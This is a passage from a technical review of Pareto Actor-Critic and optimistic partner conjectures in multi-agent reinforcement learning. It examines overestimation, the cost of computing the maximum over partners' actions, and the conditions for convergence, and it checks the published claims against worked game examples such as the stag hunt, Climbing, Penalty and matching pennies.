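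The target also depends only on the game and agent i's own policy, not on how the partners behaved when the data was collected. For a given joint action, the reward and next state follow from the game's rules, and the target maximises over the partners' next actions instead of using the ones they took. Old experience therefore remains usable after the partners change, which removes one effect of non-stationarity. Tan and colleagues store past episodes and train on samples from them.

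Christianos and colleagues did not analyse whether the critic converges. Tan and colleagues partly address this by proving that the exact update is a contraction. When it is applied to two different joint Q-functions, the largest gap between them shrinks to at most γ times its previous size. Repeated updates therefore converge to a single set of values if agent i's policy is fixed, but convergence of the whole learning process requires stronger assumptions.

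### The algorithm

Each agent carries out these steps, and all agents do so at the same time:

1. It samples an action from its own policy, using only its own observation. The agents act together, and the algorithm records the state, the joint action, each agent's reward and the next state.
2. For the next state, it draws an action from its policy and searches its critic for the combination of the others' actions with the highest Q-value.
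3. It adds the discounted Q-value to the recorded reward and moves the critic's estimate for the recorded joint action towards the sum.
4. For the recorded state, it finds the most helpful reply to each of its own actions and averages the resulting Q-values to obtain the baseline.
5. It makes its recorded action more probable if the Q-value with the most helpful reply lies above the baseline, and less probable if it lies below.
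6. It returns to step 1 with the new policy.

The states, the rewards and the joint actions in step 1 come from real play. The partners' actions in steps 2 and 4 are conjectured, and the partners may never have taken them in those states. Both searches go through every combination of the partners' actions, so they need much more computation as the number of agents grows.

### Two reasons for overestimation

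A critic trained in this way tends to overestimate returns, for two largely unrelated reasons. One is that real partners do worse than the conjecture assumes. Suppose two agents play the stag hunt repeatedly, choosing their actions at random, with γ = 0.9. Agent 1 receives 2.25 per round on average, so its return is 2.25/(1 − 0.9) = 22.5. A critic that assumes the best reply from agent 2 in every round estimates 3.5/(1 − 0.9) = 35. This estimate is correct under the conjecture, so more data would not lower it. The gap closes only if the partners improve. When both agents always play A, the conjectured and actual returns are both 40.

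The other reason is statistical, since even estimates that are right on average will sometimes be too high, and the maximum tends to select those. Suppose two partners have two actions each, and their four joint actions have the same true value. If the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors, the largest estimate exceeds the true value by about 1.03 standard deviations on average. With four such partners, there are 16 joint actions and the excess is about 1.77 standard deviations. The target passes this excess on to earlier states, where another maximum adds to it. This overestimation would occur even with perfect partners, and it shrinks as the estimates become more accurate.

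In single-agent learning, overestimates tend to correct themselves, because the agent tries the overrated action, gets a lower return than expected and lowers its estimate. Here the overrated action is a joint one, which agent i can't try alone. If the other agents have no incentive to play their part, or have learned to act differently, agent i can keep choosing its own part without ever seeing the outcome that would lower the estimate.

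Overestimation does no harm if it raises the value of all of an agent's options equally. In the repeated stag hunt, the critic overestimates future value by 0.9 × 12.5 = 11.25 after either action, so A's lead over B is unaffected. Harm arises when actions lead to different states and the critic overestimates some of those states more than others, such as those where success requires difficult coordination.

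Single-agent methods commonly reduce overestimation by training two critics and using the lower estimate. This helps when noise causes the overestimation, but not when the conjecture does, because two accurate critics of π⁺ would both give 35 in the repeated stag hunt. Tan and colleagues instead change the critic's loss, weighting squared errors by τ when the target is above the estimate and by 1 − τ when it is below. If the targets are 4 and 0 equally often, the critic settles on 2 for τ = 0.5 but on 1 for τ = 0.25, so a low τ could offset overestimation from either source. Tan and colleagues introduced τ for a different purpose, to represent companies' attitudes to risk, and they call values below 0.5 "aggressive", although these give the lower estimates.

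### Longer targets

Christianos and colleagues deal with overestimation by using N-step targets. Instead of one real reward followed by a conjectured value, the target contains N real rewards:

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(N−1) r_(N−1) + γ^N max Qᵢ⁺(s_N, aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ′),

where r₀ is the reward for the joint action that the critic is evaluating and the maximum again runs over the others' actions. With N = 1, this is the target in the loss above.

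In a comparison of N = 1, 2, 5 and 10 on a two-agent foraging task, the critic overestimated with N = 1, and the agents ended with lower returns than with the longer targets. This result fits the account above but does not separate the two causes of overestimation. A longer target reduces both, because it contains more of what the real partners achieved and takes a maximum only once every N steps. It also carries reward information back to earlier states more quickly, which could improve learning even if the critic did not overestimate.

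For the repeated stag hunt, we can calculate the effect of the partner's behaviour alone. The table gives V⁺, the value an error-free critic would settle on while both agents keep playing at random. Their actual return is 22.5.

| N | Critic's value | Excess over the actual return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.0 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 29.1 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 25.6 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 24.4 | 1.9 |

Most of the improvement comes from the first few steps. As N grows, the excess approaches 1.25, because the agent still assumes a helpful reply in the current round. The joint Q-function becomes an ordinary one, which describes what happens if the partners behave as they do now. The conjecture is then used only when the actor chooses a reply to its present action.

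Christianos and colleagues acknowledge that the longer targets have no theoretical justification. With N = 5, the target is computed as if the partners behaved as observed for four more steps after the joint action being evaluated, then became as helpful as possible. The observed steps follow the actual joint policy π and the later ones follow π⁺, so the critic learns the value of neither policy. It also cannot reuse old experience as freely, because the rewards after the first step depend on how the partners behaved when that experience was collected.

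Degris and colleagues' ratios could in principle correct the mixture, but they would discard most of the data. If the partner in the stag hunt plays at random, it follows the conjecture for four steps in a row only one time in 16. The correction would multiply the weight of those sequences by 16 and discard the rest.

Other methods also use multi-step targets without correction. *Self-Imitation Learning via Generalized Lower Bound Q-learning* (2020) explains that the estimates then converge faster but to a biased value, and that in general the bias can go in either direction. In Pareto Actor-Critic, the direction is known as long as the agent's own policy stays fixed and noise has no effect. Real partners cannot earn agent i more than the most helpful ones would, so the N-step value lies between the actual return and the conjectured one.

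The lower value can also bring back the problem that the conjecture was supposed to solve. In the choice between a reward of 3 and the stag hunt, the one-step target gave the hunt a value of 3.15. With N = 2, the target uses the hunt's real payoff instead of the conjectured one. Against a partner that still plays at random, this comes to 0.9 × 2.25 = 2.03, so agent 1 learns to take the 3. It then enters the hunt less and less often, so both agents have fewer chances to learn to play A there. Entering would look worthwhile again only if each agent played A in the hunt with a probability above about 0.85.

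## How can the maximum be computed when there are many agents?

An agent that acts on the conjecture has to find the others' most helpful reply, and the number of possible replies grows exponentially with the number of agents. With n agents and m actions each, the agent must compare m^(n−1) combinations of the others' actions. In Tan and colleagues' study, each company adjusts four things at once: how many users' devices to include, how fast they compute, how much bandwidth they get and how coarsely they round the numbers they send. Each can go down, stay the same or go up, so a company has 3⁴ = 81 actions. Two rivals have 6,561 combinations of actions, and three have 531,441.

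This up-or-down scheme already keeps the number of joint actions small. If each company chose directly among ten levels for each of the four quantities, it would have 10,000 actions, and two rivals would have 100 million joint actions.

### Evaluating every combination in one pass

Christianos and colleagues search exhaustively over the other agents' joint actions. Their critic takes the state and the others' actions as inputs and has one output for each of agent i's own actions. Adding another agent with m actions adds only a few inputs to this critic, whereas a network with one output per joint action would need m times as many outputs. The algorithm evaluates every combination of the others' actions in a single batched pass. The highest value in each output column is the conjectured value of the corresponding action of agent i.

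Parallel hardware makes this fast as long as the batch fits into memory. With three agents, Tan and colleagues needed about 48 milliseconds per training episode, compared with 30 for MAPPO, a widely used actor-critic method without the conjecture. Choosing an action took about the same time with either method, because a trained actor does not search. But the batch needs a row for every combination:

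| Agents | Combinations of the others' actions | Memory, exhaustive search | Memory, MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81 | 536 MB | 512 MB |
| 3 | 6,561 | 2,132 MB | 498 MB |
| 4 | 531,441 | out of memory | 524 MB |
| 5 | 43,046,721 | out of memory | 524 MB |

Going from two agents to three added about 0.25 MB per row. At that rate, four agents would need about 130 GB, more than the graphics card's 24 GB. Processing the batch in pieces would avoid the memory limit, but the computation would still grow 81-fold with each new agent.

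### Coordination graphs

One way to avoid the list is to assume that the joint Q-function has a simple structure. A coordination graph has a node for each agent and an edge between agents whose actions affect each other's value. The joint value is a sum of individual and pairwise terms:

Q(s, a) = Σ Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) + Σ Qᵢⱼ(s, aᵢ, aⱼ),

where the first sum runs over agents and the second over edges. For nine agents with six actions each and an edge between every pair, the terms have 54 + 36 × 36 = 1,350 values per state, compared with about 10 million joint actions.

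Message passing then finds the maximum. Suppose three agents form a line, with agent 2 in the middle. For each action a₂, agent 1 works out the most it could contribute,

max [Q₁(s, a₁) + Q₁₂(s, a₁, a₂)], where the maximum runs over a₁,

and sends these numbers to agent 2. Agent 3 does the same. Agent 2 adds both messages to its own Q₂(s, a₂), and the total for each action is the highest joint value available with that action. This is exactly the rating that the conjecture requires. With 81 actions per agent, the two messages take 13,122 sums, while an exhaustive search would evaluate 531,441 joint actions.

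According to *Deep Coordination Graphs*, k rounds of messages among n agents with m actions each, connected by E edges, take on the order of k × m × (n + m) × E steps. With eight agents, six actions each and an edge between every pair, ten rounds take about 23,500 steps, whereas an exhaustive search would have to check about 1.7 million joint actions.

The result is exact if the graph has no cycles, as in the line. Three agents that are all connected to each other form a cycle, so a message can travel round and influence its sender. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that convergence is not guaranteed in this case, but reports near-optimal results for up to ten agents after ten rounds with damping, which blends each new message with the previous one.

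Removing edges until no cycles remain makes message passing exact, but it also limits the functions the critic can represent. *Deep Coordination Graphs* tested this tradeoff in a game where eight agents hunt eight prey. Two agents that attack together earn 10, and the team loses 2 when an agent attacks alone. With every pair connected, all training runs succeeded, even though the maximum was only approximate. With a line or a star, which have no cycles, some runs succeeded and others failed completely. A possible reason is that the early successful captures in the failed runs involved pairs without an edge, so the critic had no term for those pairs.

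*Context-Aware Sparse Deep Coordination Graphs* (2021) points out that running message passing before every action also requires more computation and communication than many applications allow. Pareto Actor-Critic avoids this problem because it needs the maximum only during training.

### What pairwise terms leave out

Christianos and colleagues combined the two methods in PACDCG, a version of Pareto Actor-Critic that uses a coordination graph as its critic. It works only in shared-reward games because the graph method has that restriction. PACDCG found the best joint action in the two-agent Climbing and Penalty games. Both are easy for a coordination graph because, with two agents, a single pairwise term can represent the whole payoff table.

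In a three-agent version of Climbing, PACDCG settled on a worse equilibrium. Christianos and colleagues suspect that the pairwise terms are to blame, and the payoffs support them. All agents receive 11 if everyone plays A and 7 if everyone plays B. Two As and a B give −30, and one A and two Bs give 0. Start with the payoff for three As, subtract the three payoffs with one B, add the three with two Bs, and subtract the payoff for three Bs:

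11 − (−90) + 0 − 7 = 94.

This calculation gives 0 for any sum of individual and pairwise terms. For instance, the term for agents 1 and 2 both playing A is added when agent 3 plays A and subtracted when agent 3 plays B. The other terms cancel in the same way, so no pairwise critic can reproduce this game.

The error is also large enough to change which joint action is chosen. The least-squares fit to all 27 joint actions, weighted equally, gives (A, A, A) a value of −9.4 instead of 11, and (B, B, B) a value of 10.6 instead of 7. Because 10.6 is the highest fitted value, even a perfect search would return (B, B, B), which is the wrong joint action.

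The foraging results fit this explanation. With two agents, only PACDCG and Pareto Actor-Critic had returns clearly above zero. With three agents, PACDCG's return was about 0.6 out of a possible 1, apparently because it could not collect items that needed all three. But the explanation does not account for Boulder Push, in which two agents must push a boulder together. PACDCG's return there was only slightly above zero, out of a possible 1.35. Pairwise terms can represent any function of two agents' actions, so the low return must have another cause.

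PACDCG also ran on two StarCraft combat tasks with seven and nine agents, where exhaustive search was not feasible, so the approximation is computationally feasible at that size. These runs don't show that optimism still helps with that many agents, because the tasks do not combine a high reward for coordination with a high penalty for failure, and other algorithms solved them too. Christianos and colleagues avoided riskier tasks with many agents because the agents would rarely find the few successful joint actions by chance.

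Three-way terms would solve the three-agent Climbing game, and small teams still have a manageable number of them. For example, nine agents with six actions each have 84 groups of three and 18,144 three-way values. However, the critic needs more experience to learn these values, according to *Deep Coordination Graphs*. *Action-Graph Policies* (Gupta, Hare and colleagues, 2026) also states that such sums cannot, in general, capture coordination among larger groups without becoming intractable.

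### Monotonic mixing

A stronger assumption makes the maximum almost free. In QMIX, each agent has its own value Qᵢ for each of its actions, and a mixing network combines these into a joint value Q_tot. The network can take any form in which Q_tot never falls when one of the Qᵢ rises:

∂Q_tot / ∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i.

If each agent chooses the action with its own highest value, the team also reaches the highest Q_tot. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that the algorithm therefore doesn't have to evaluate the joint actions. With n agents and m actions each, it compares n × m values instead of m^n.

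A monotonic critic cannot exactly represent payoffs in which an agent's best action depends on what the others do at the same time step. *QMIX* (2018) acknowledges this limitation, and *MAVEN* (2019) calls such payoffs nonmonotonic. The limitation is serious for the conjecture because, under a monotonic critic, the most helpful reply is the same whatever agent i does. The critic therefore cannot represent the Penalty game, where A and C are each the best reply to the other.

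The simplest mixing function is a plain sum. Fitted to the two-agent Climbing game with all joint actions weighted equally, it values (A, A) at −9.2 instead of 11 and (C, C) at 8.8 instead of 5. Each agent's values rank its actions by their average payoff against the other agent's actions, so the maximum brings back the averaging that the conjecture was meant to replace. More flexible monotonic functions can also misvalue joint actions. *Weighted QMIX* (2020) gives an example in which QMIX values the best joint action at −12 instead of 8, and shows that such errors can occur even with unlimited computation and complete exploration. In the hunting game with a penalty of 2, both QMIX and the plain sum ended with a return of zero.

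Several newer methods relax the constraint, with mixed success. *Beyond Monotonicity* (2025) removes it, but then the network's structure no longer guarantees that the agents' individual choices maximise the joint value. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyse three other methods in *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. With Weighted QMIX, which puts less weight on errors at inferior joint actions, learners may abandon the best joint action even if they start there. With QPLEX, they may stay at an inferior one, and with ResQ, they may find the best one and then leave it.

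Tao and colleagues propose learning in several rounds, where a joint action counts only by how much it improves on the previous round's joint action. Suppose the first round ends at (C, C) in the Climbing game, worth 5. In the next round, (A, A) counts as 6, (B, B) as 2, (C, B) as 1 and everything else as 0, including the joint actions that were worth −30. A now has the highest average for both agents. In their experiments, the method outperformed existing ones on hunting and StarCraft tasks.

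*Bridging MARL to SARL* (2026) finds the maximum with computation that grows linearly with the number of agents, by letting every agent's term depend on a shared summary of what all agents observe. According to the paper, this exploits structure and does not remove the exponential problem in general. Once the summary is fixed, the joint value is a sum over agents, so in a one-state game such as Climbing the method has the same limitation as any other sum over agents.

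### A learned conjecture generator

Tan and colleagues keep an unrestricted critic and train a second network to guess its maximum. The inputs to this generator are agent i's action, agent i's observation and a summary of the others' observations. A softmax turns its output into a probability distribution p over the others' actions. Training reduces the loss

−Σ p(a₋ᵢ) Qᵢ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) + χ × KL(p ‖ p̄),

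where p̄ is a moving average of how the others have actually behaved and χ is a constant. KL(p ‖ p̄), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum of p × ln(p / p̄) over all the others' joint actions, and it grows as p moves away from p̄. The first part of the loss rewards optimism, and the second pulls the guess towards observed behaviour.

The second part can undo the first. If the generator can produce any distribution, the loss is lowest when p is proportional to p̄ × e^(Q/χ). The table applies this to the stag hunt, where A is worth 4 and B is worth 3 under full optimism.

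| Partner's past behaviour | χ | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plays A half the time | 1 | 3.93 | 2.73 |
| Plays A half the time | 10 | 2.39 | 2.52 |
| Plays A 1% of the time | 1 | 1.42 | 2.03 |

The agent prefers B again if χ is large or if its partner has almost stopped choosing A. The generator is therefore closer to Claus and Boutilier's Combined rule than to the pure conjecture.

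The generator version's advantage is its low memory use, which was between 490 and 508 MB with two to five agents, about the same as MAPPO's. Training with three agents took 37 milliseconds per episode, less than with exhaustive search. The rewards were usually competitive, but they fell below MAPPO's in a test that included a language task.

The memory figures suggest that the generator does not have an output for every combination of rivals' actions, since four rivals would require 43 million outputs. In their analysis of larger groups, Tan and colleagues assume a separate distribution for each rival, which would need only 4 × 81 = 324 outputs. Such a generator can represent any single best reply but may not find it. Suppose two rivals' actions affect agent i's return according to the Climbing payoffs. If the generator starts from uniform distributions, the first part of the loss makes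 A less likely for both rivals, because A's average is −6.3 for each. Relative overgeneralisation then occurs inside the agent's own model of its rivals.

### What the error bound says

Tan and colleagues also prove a bound on the generator's error, the gap between the critic's true maximum and its average value under p:

error ≤ C × √KL(p ‖ p⁺),

where C is a constant and p⁺ is the best reply. But p⁺ gives one combination a probability of 1 and all the others 0, while a softmax gives every combination some probability. The divergence therefore contains divisions by zero and is infinite. The bound is true, but it says only that the error is at most infinity. Tan and colleagues argue further that the error grows no faster than the square root of the number of agents. This assumes a small divergence for each rival, so it fails for the same reason.

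Their proof names the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(p⁺ ‖ p), which is finite. It equals −ln p\*, where p\* is the probability that the generator gives to the best combination. If L is the largest difference in Q-value between two replies, a standard inequality then gives

error ≤ L × √(−½ ln p\*).

The error can never exceed L, so this bound is informative only if p\* is above e⁻² ≈ 0.135. A generator that starts out uniform over 6,561 combinations gives the best one a probability of only 0.00015. A direct argument gives a tighter bound, (1 − p\*) × L. At p\* = 0.9, this is 0.1 L, compared with 0.23 L from the square-root formula.

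Even 0.1 L can be too much when miscoordination is heavily penalised. If agent 1 plays A in the Penalty game, the best reply, C, earns 10 and the worst earns −100. With a generator that puts 0.9 on the best reply and 0.1 on the worst, the estimated value of A is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1. With the same accuracy, the estimated value of the cautious action B is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so the agent chooses B and misses the reward of 10.

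## Under what conditions does the conjecture lead to the best joint policy?

Even an agent that searches its partners' replies without error finds the best joint policy only if four conditions hold. The agents must agree on what is best, there must be only one best joint action, the critic's values must be correct, and each agent must know enough to choose its part of that action. A short proof shows that the agents then coordinate without communicating.

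### The case in which it works

In symbols, Christianos and colleagues' condition for a no-conflict game is

arg max Gᵢ(π) = arg max Gⱼ(π) for all agents i and j,

where both maxima run over joint policies.

Take a game with one state, and let a\* be the only joint action that gives every agent its highest payoff. Let each critic be exact, so that Qᵢ is agent i's true payoff table. If agent i considers aᵢ\*, its own part of a\*, the most helpful reply is the rest of a\*, and the rating is Qᵢ(a\*). If it considers any other action, no reply can complete a\*. Every joint action still available is worth less than Qᵢ(a\*), so the best of them is too:

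max Qᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) < Qᵢ(a\*) = max Qᵢ(aᵢ\*, a₋ᵢ) for every aᵢ ≠ aᵢ\*,

where the maxima run over a₋ᵢ. Each agent therefore picks its own part of a\*, and together they play it. This is a Nash equilibrium, since no deviation can improve on an agent's highest payoff.

The critic's estimates can be slightly wrong without changing the agents' choices. In the Climbing game, agent 1 rates its actions at 11, 7 and 6, and agent 2 rates its own at 11, 7 and 5. For both agents, the best action is rated 4 higher than the second best, so errors smaller than 2 in the individual Q-values cannot change either choice. In the stag hunt the gap is 1, so the errors must stay below 0.5.

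With many states, the same argument applies in each state where the agents agree on a single best joint action, if the critic's values are based on the best joint play afterwards. But the no-conflict condition concerns returns from the start of the game, so it does not guarantee agreement in every state. Suppose (A, A) gives both agents 10 and ends the game, while any other joint action leads to a second game in which they want different outcomes and neither can get more than 3. This is a no-conflict game, because every best joint policy begins with (A, A). An agent that explores can still reach the second game, where the proof does not apply.

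Even an exact joint critic would not be enough to find the best joint policy without the maximum over partners' actions. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Baisero and colleagues, 2024) compares critics that use all agents' histories (their past observations and actions) with critics that use only one agent's history. It proves that both give the same expected policy gradient, because the gradient averages over the partners' actions either way. In the Climbing game, both kinds of learner settled on the suboptimal (C, C), although the joint critic can represent the whole payoff table.

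### Several equally good joint actions

In the Penalty game, A and C both have a conjectured value of 10, and the proof fails because a\* is not unique. Each agent picks its part of a best joint action, but the two agents may pick parts of different ones. If both break the tie at random, they play (A, C) or (C, A) half the time and get 10, and they play (A, A) or (C, C) the other half and get −100. Their average is −45, whereas they would get 2 if both played B.

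A fixed tie-breaking rule helps only if it ranks joint actions. If each agent chooses the alphabetically first of its own tied actions, both play A and get −100 every time. If both instead choose the alphabetically first tied joint action, (A, C), agent 1 plays A, agent 2 plays C, and they get 10.

Even this rule works only if both agents' critics have the same tie. Suppose agent 1's critic values (A, C) at 10.01 and (C, A) at 10, while agent 2's critic has the two values swapped. Neither critic has a tie, so both agents play A. A single shared critic would prevent this in a shared-reward game, but the agents in Pareto Actor-Critic have separate critics.

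The actor's loss does not favour either optimum. If agent 1 starts with a uniform policy, its baseline is (10 + 2 + 10)/3 = 7.33, and the gradients on the logits are 0.89 for A, −1.78 for B and 0.89 for C. The probabilities of A and C rise equally as B's falls, until each is one half. If A starts slightly ahead of C, the gradient widens the gap. But this depends only on agent 1's policy, so agent 2 may just as easily drift towards the action that does not coordinate with A.

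The exploration bonus makes the problem worse. Christianos and colleagues reward randomness in the policy, with a weight β that falls from 4 to 0.1 in the Penalty game. The ideal policy under this bonus plays each action with probability proportional to e^(value/β), so it gives A and C equal probability for any β.

Their runs still reached 10, so something other than the loss must have broken the tie. It may have been the critics, since they learn from the same joint actions. If the agents play (A, C) more often than (C, A) early on, both critics may raise the value of (A, C) sooner. At β = 0.1, a lead in value of only 0.5 makes an agent prefer one of the two actions with a probability above 99%. Breaking the tie this way would depend on luck in training, so the method does not guarantee it.

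Garrido-Merchán explains that, in general, treating a shared-reward game as a single-agent problem over joint actions preserves the best achievable value but does not determine which of several optimal joint actions each agent will aim for. He concludes that centralised critics also need a "selection device". Optimism, which he counts as one, rules out (B, B) in the Penalty game but cannot choose between two equally good alternatives.

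Some learning rules can coordinate agents on an optimal joint action. Zhang, Shamma and Li (2024), in *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, combine a critic for each agent's joint Q-function with learning rules designed for matrix games. One of these is log-linear learning, in which one agent at a time responds to the others' latest actions and occasionally makes a mistake. In a shared-reward matrix game, the long-run probability of a joint action is proportional to (1/ε)^reward, where ε is the rate of mistakes. In the Penalty game with ε = 0.37, the agents would spend 99.97% of the time at (A, C) or (C, A). They rarely miscoordinate because the agent that moves already knows its partner's action.

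This rule fails in the stag hunt, where it favours hunting hare. Zhang and colleagues also use another rule, under which agents come to play only the joint actions with the highest total reward as mistakes become rare. In a no-conflict game, all agents like these joint actions best. Each agent is either "content" and normally repeats its action, or "discontent" and picks at random. A high reward makes a discontent agent more likely to become content. The rule requires that every group of agents can affect the payoff of someone outside the group.

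Exploration is very slow, however, because a content agent tries something new with a probability of at most εⁿ, where n is the number of agents. For ε = 0.1, this bound is 1% with two agents and one in ten billion with ten.

### When a partner lacks information

Suppose agent 1 can take a safe action worth 6 or rely on its partner. If it relies on its partner, both earn 10 when the partner's action matches a hidden state and 0 otherwise. The state has two equally likely values. Neither agent can observe it, but the critic receives it during training.

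The critic correctly learns that a match is worth 10 and a mismatch 0. The conjecture then selects the matching reply in each state and values reliance at 10. A real partner has to guess, so reliance is worth only 5, and the agent gives up a certain 6 for it. More data would not help, because every value in the critic is already correct. The error comes from maximising before averaging over the states:

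0.5 × max(10, 0) + 0.5 × max(0, 10) = 10,

whereas a partner that must choose one reply for both states gets

max(0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0, 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10) = 5.

If the partner has a clue that is right with probability q, relying on the partner gives an expected reward of 10q. The optimistic choice is then correct whenever q exceeds 0.6, so the conjecture does no harm when the partner is reasonably well informed.

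The algorithm introduces this error when it approximates π⁺₋ᵢ by maximising a Q-function that takes the state as an input. The definition of π⁺₋ᵢ does not contain the error, because π⁺₋ᵢ is a policy that the partners could follow, and with decentralised execution a partner's policy can use only what that partner has observed.

Critics that receive the state can give actors misleading values even without the conjecture. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) attributes this to a mismatch between the actor, which has to choose based on its history, and the critic, whose values don't account for what the agents know. Lyu and colleagues prove that the resulting policy gradient can be biased. One of their examples is Dec-Tiger, in which two agents face two doors, one hiding a tiger. Listening gives a reward of −2 and indicates the tiger's side with 85% accuracy.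 The agents receive 20 if both open the safe door, −100 if they open different doors, and −50 if both open the tiger's door.

Suppose each agent listens twice and then opens the door its own observations favour, guessing if they are balanced. The agents open different doors about a quarter of the time, so opening earns −12.2 on average. But if both have heard the tiger on the left twice, opening the right-hand door earns an expected 19.93. A critic that receives only the tiger's position assigns the same value to another round of listening whatever the agents have heard, so the agents cannot learn from it how valuable their information is.

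The conjecture itself also leads agent 1 to overvalue listening. If agent 1 listens, a partner that knew the tiger's position could open the safe door alone and earn 9, so under the conjecture listening is worth at least 9 from the start. A real partner that opened a door before hearing anything would average 0.5 × 9 − 0.5 × 101 = −46.

As a remedy, Lyu and colleagues recommend a critic that takes both the state and the agents' histories as input. Its values are correct on average for the agents' current policies, so the gradient is unbiased. Christianos and colleagues similarly suggest, for their own method, either including the whole history in the state or giving the critic a memory. Neither change fixes the conjecture, because it still takes the maximum before the average. In the example with the safe action, there is no history to add, and reliance would still have a conjectured value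 of 10.

Leaving out the state would solve that example but not the general problem. In another of Lyu and colleagues' games, two agents each see a random bit. The team earns 10 if each agent's action matches the other's bit, −10 if neither does, and 0 if only one does. No pair of policies can average more than 0. But a critic that takes both agents' observations as inputs receives both bits, so the conjectured partner always matches agent 1's bit. Agent 1 matches its partner's bit half the time, so each of its actions appears to be worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, and it would turn down a safe reward of 3.

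A correct conjecture would have to maximise over rules that map the partner's own observations to actions. A partner with three actions and ten possible observations has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 such rules.

Removing the state from the critic also has a drawback. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan, 2025) shows that, for linear critics, including the state removes errors that arise when an agent's memory treats different situations as the same. The critic in *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion* (Louette, Sánchez Roncero and colleagues, 2026) uses both the state and the actor's own memory. It keeps the gradient unbiased, and in drone experiments it learned faster than a critic with the state and the full history. Such a critic would be a better basis for the conjecture, but the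 partners' replies would still need the same restriction.

How much this matters depends on the task. Lyu and colleagues found no large differences between critics on most of the popular benchmarks they tried, which they attribute to how little information is hidden from the agents in those benchmarks. They advise against purely state-based critics in tasks where agents must actively gather information, which are also the tasks where the conjecture is least trustworthy.

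### Joint actions that nobody has tried

The proof also assumes that the critic has an accurate value for a\*, which it can learn reliably only if the agents play a\* at some point. A neural network may estimate this value from similar joint actions, but the estimate could be badly wrong in the Climbing game, where the reward is 11 for (A, A) and −30 for (A, B) and (B, A).

Suppose the agents have tried every joint action except (A, A), and the critics' estimate for it is still 0. Agent 1 rates A at 0, B at 7 and C at 6, and agent 2 rates A at 0, B at 7 and C at 5. Both learn to avoid A, which makes (A, A) even less likely. How long this lasts depends on the exploration bonus. In the two-agent Climbing game, Christianos and colleagues lower the bonus weight from 20 to 0.1. At 20, agents with these ratings would still try (A, A) about once in 14 rounds, but at 0.1 they would almost never try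 it.

Under the conjecture, A's rating does not depend on how often the partner plays A, so the agents only have to play (A, A) often enough for the critics to learn its value.

In larger games, the agents may not even be able to find the best joint action. Christianos and colleagues estimate that ten agents on a 20 × 20 grid could face 10²⁶ states. With four actions each, the agents have about a million joint actions in every state, so they can try only a tiny fraction of the possibilities. Whether the conjecture is correct then depends on how well the critic generalises.

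### Policy improvement under the conjecture

Christianos and colleagues offer a guarantee for the actor, based on Degris and colleagues' off-policy theorems. If the learning rate is small enough and the policy has separate parameters for every state, an update does not lower the conjectured value of any state:

V⁺(s) after the update ≥ V⁺(s) before it, for every state s.

In the Climbing game, this is enough to reach the best joint action. Agent 1's conjectured value is 11 times its probability of playing A, plus 7 times that of B and 6 times that of C. This sum does not depend on the partner's policy, so it is highest only when Agent 1 always plays A.

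But the guarantee concerns the conjectured value and not the rewards that the agents receive. The Penalty game shows how far the two can diverge if both agents start from uniform policies and follow the exact gradient:

| Both agents' policy | Conjectured value | Actual average reward |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C with probability 1/3 each | 7.3 | −19.8 |
| A and C with probability 1/2 each | 10 | −45 |

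Every step raises the conjectured value V⁺, as guaranteed, but lowers the actual reward. Improving V⁺ is useful only if the agents can eventually achieve the joint behaviour assumed in V⁺, so the conditions of the proof are still needed.

The guarantee also does not cover the networks used in practice, which share parameters between states.

### Does the critic converge to Nash values?

Tan and colleagues make the stronger claim that the critics' values converge to those of a Nash equilibrium. In their proof, they first use the contraction property to show that the values converge to a fixed point, a set of values that the update leaves unchanged. They then equate this fixed point with the Nash values.

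Matching pennies shows that the second part does not follow from the first. Two agents each show heads or tails. Agent 1 receives 1 if the coins match and −1 if they differ, and agent 2 receives the opposite. In the only equilibrium, both choose at random and receive 0 on average. Under the conjecture, agent 1 expects a matching reply to either action and agent 2 expects a differing one, so both expect 1, although their payoffs always sum to 0.

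If they play this game repeatedly with γ = 0.9, the fixed point of agent 1's critic is 10 for a match and 8 for a mismatch, while the Nash values are 1 and −1. The critic's update is still a contraction, so it converges, but to the wrong values.

To close this gap, Tan and colleagues make an assumption about the game that the critics' current values define at each stage of learning. Every equilibrium of that game must be either a global optimum, which gives all agents their highest payoff, or a saddle point, where no agent loses if the others deviate. All these equilibria must have the same value. In the appendix, they then equate the fixed point with the Nash values in a single sentence, citing this assumption and the agents' similarity.

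Matching pennies satisfies the assumption. Its equilibrium is a saddle point because an agent that plays at random has an expected payoff of 0 whatever the other does. If both critics start at their fixed points and the agents play at random forever, no update changes any value. Each critic's table is matching pennies with 9 added to every payoff, so the equilibrium remains a saddle point. The theorem's other conditions also hold, but the values never approach 1 and −1, so the theorem is false as stated.

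Hu and Wellman could use a similar assumption for Nash-Q because its target contains an equilibrium value. Tan and colleagues replace that value with a maximum, which is correct at a global optimum but not, in general, at a saddle point. The part of the theorem that covers global optima still requires something very close to the no-conflict condition in every state. Their application probably does not meet this condition, because each company's reward contains a term that falls as its rivals use more devices or send more finely rounded numbers.

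Even when a global optimum exists, the proof analyses a different update from the algorithm's. The algorithm draws the agent's next action from its policy, while the operator in the proof reuses the agent's current action in the next state. The table compares the resulting values for the repeated stag hunt with γ = 0.9, where the partner's most helpful reply is always A.

| Update | Value of playing A now | Value of playing B now |
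|---|---|---|
| Operator in the proof | 40 | 30 |
| Algorithm, while the agent still plays at random | 35.5 | 34.5 |
| Algorithm, once the agent always plays A | 40 | 39 |

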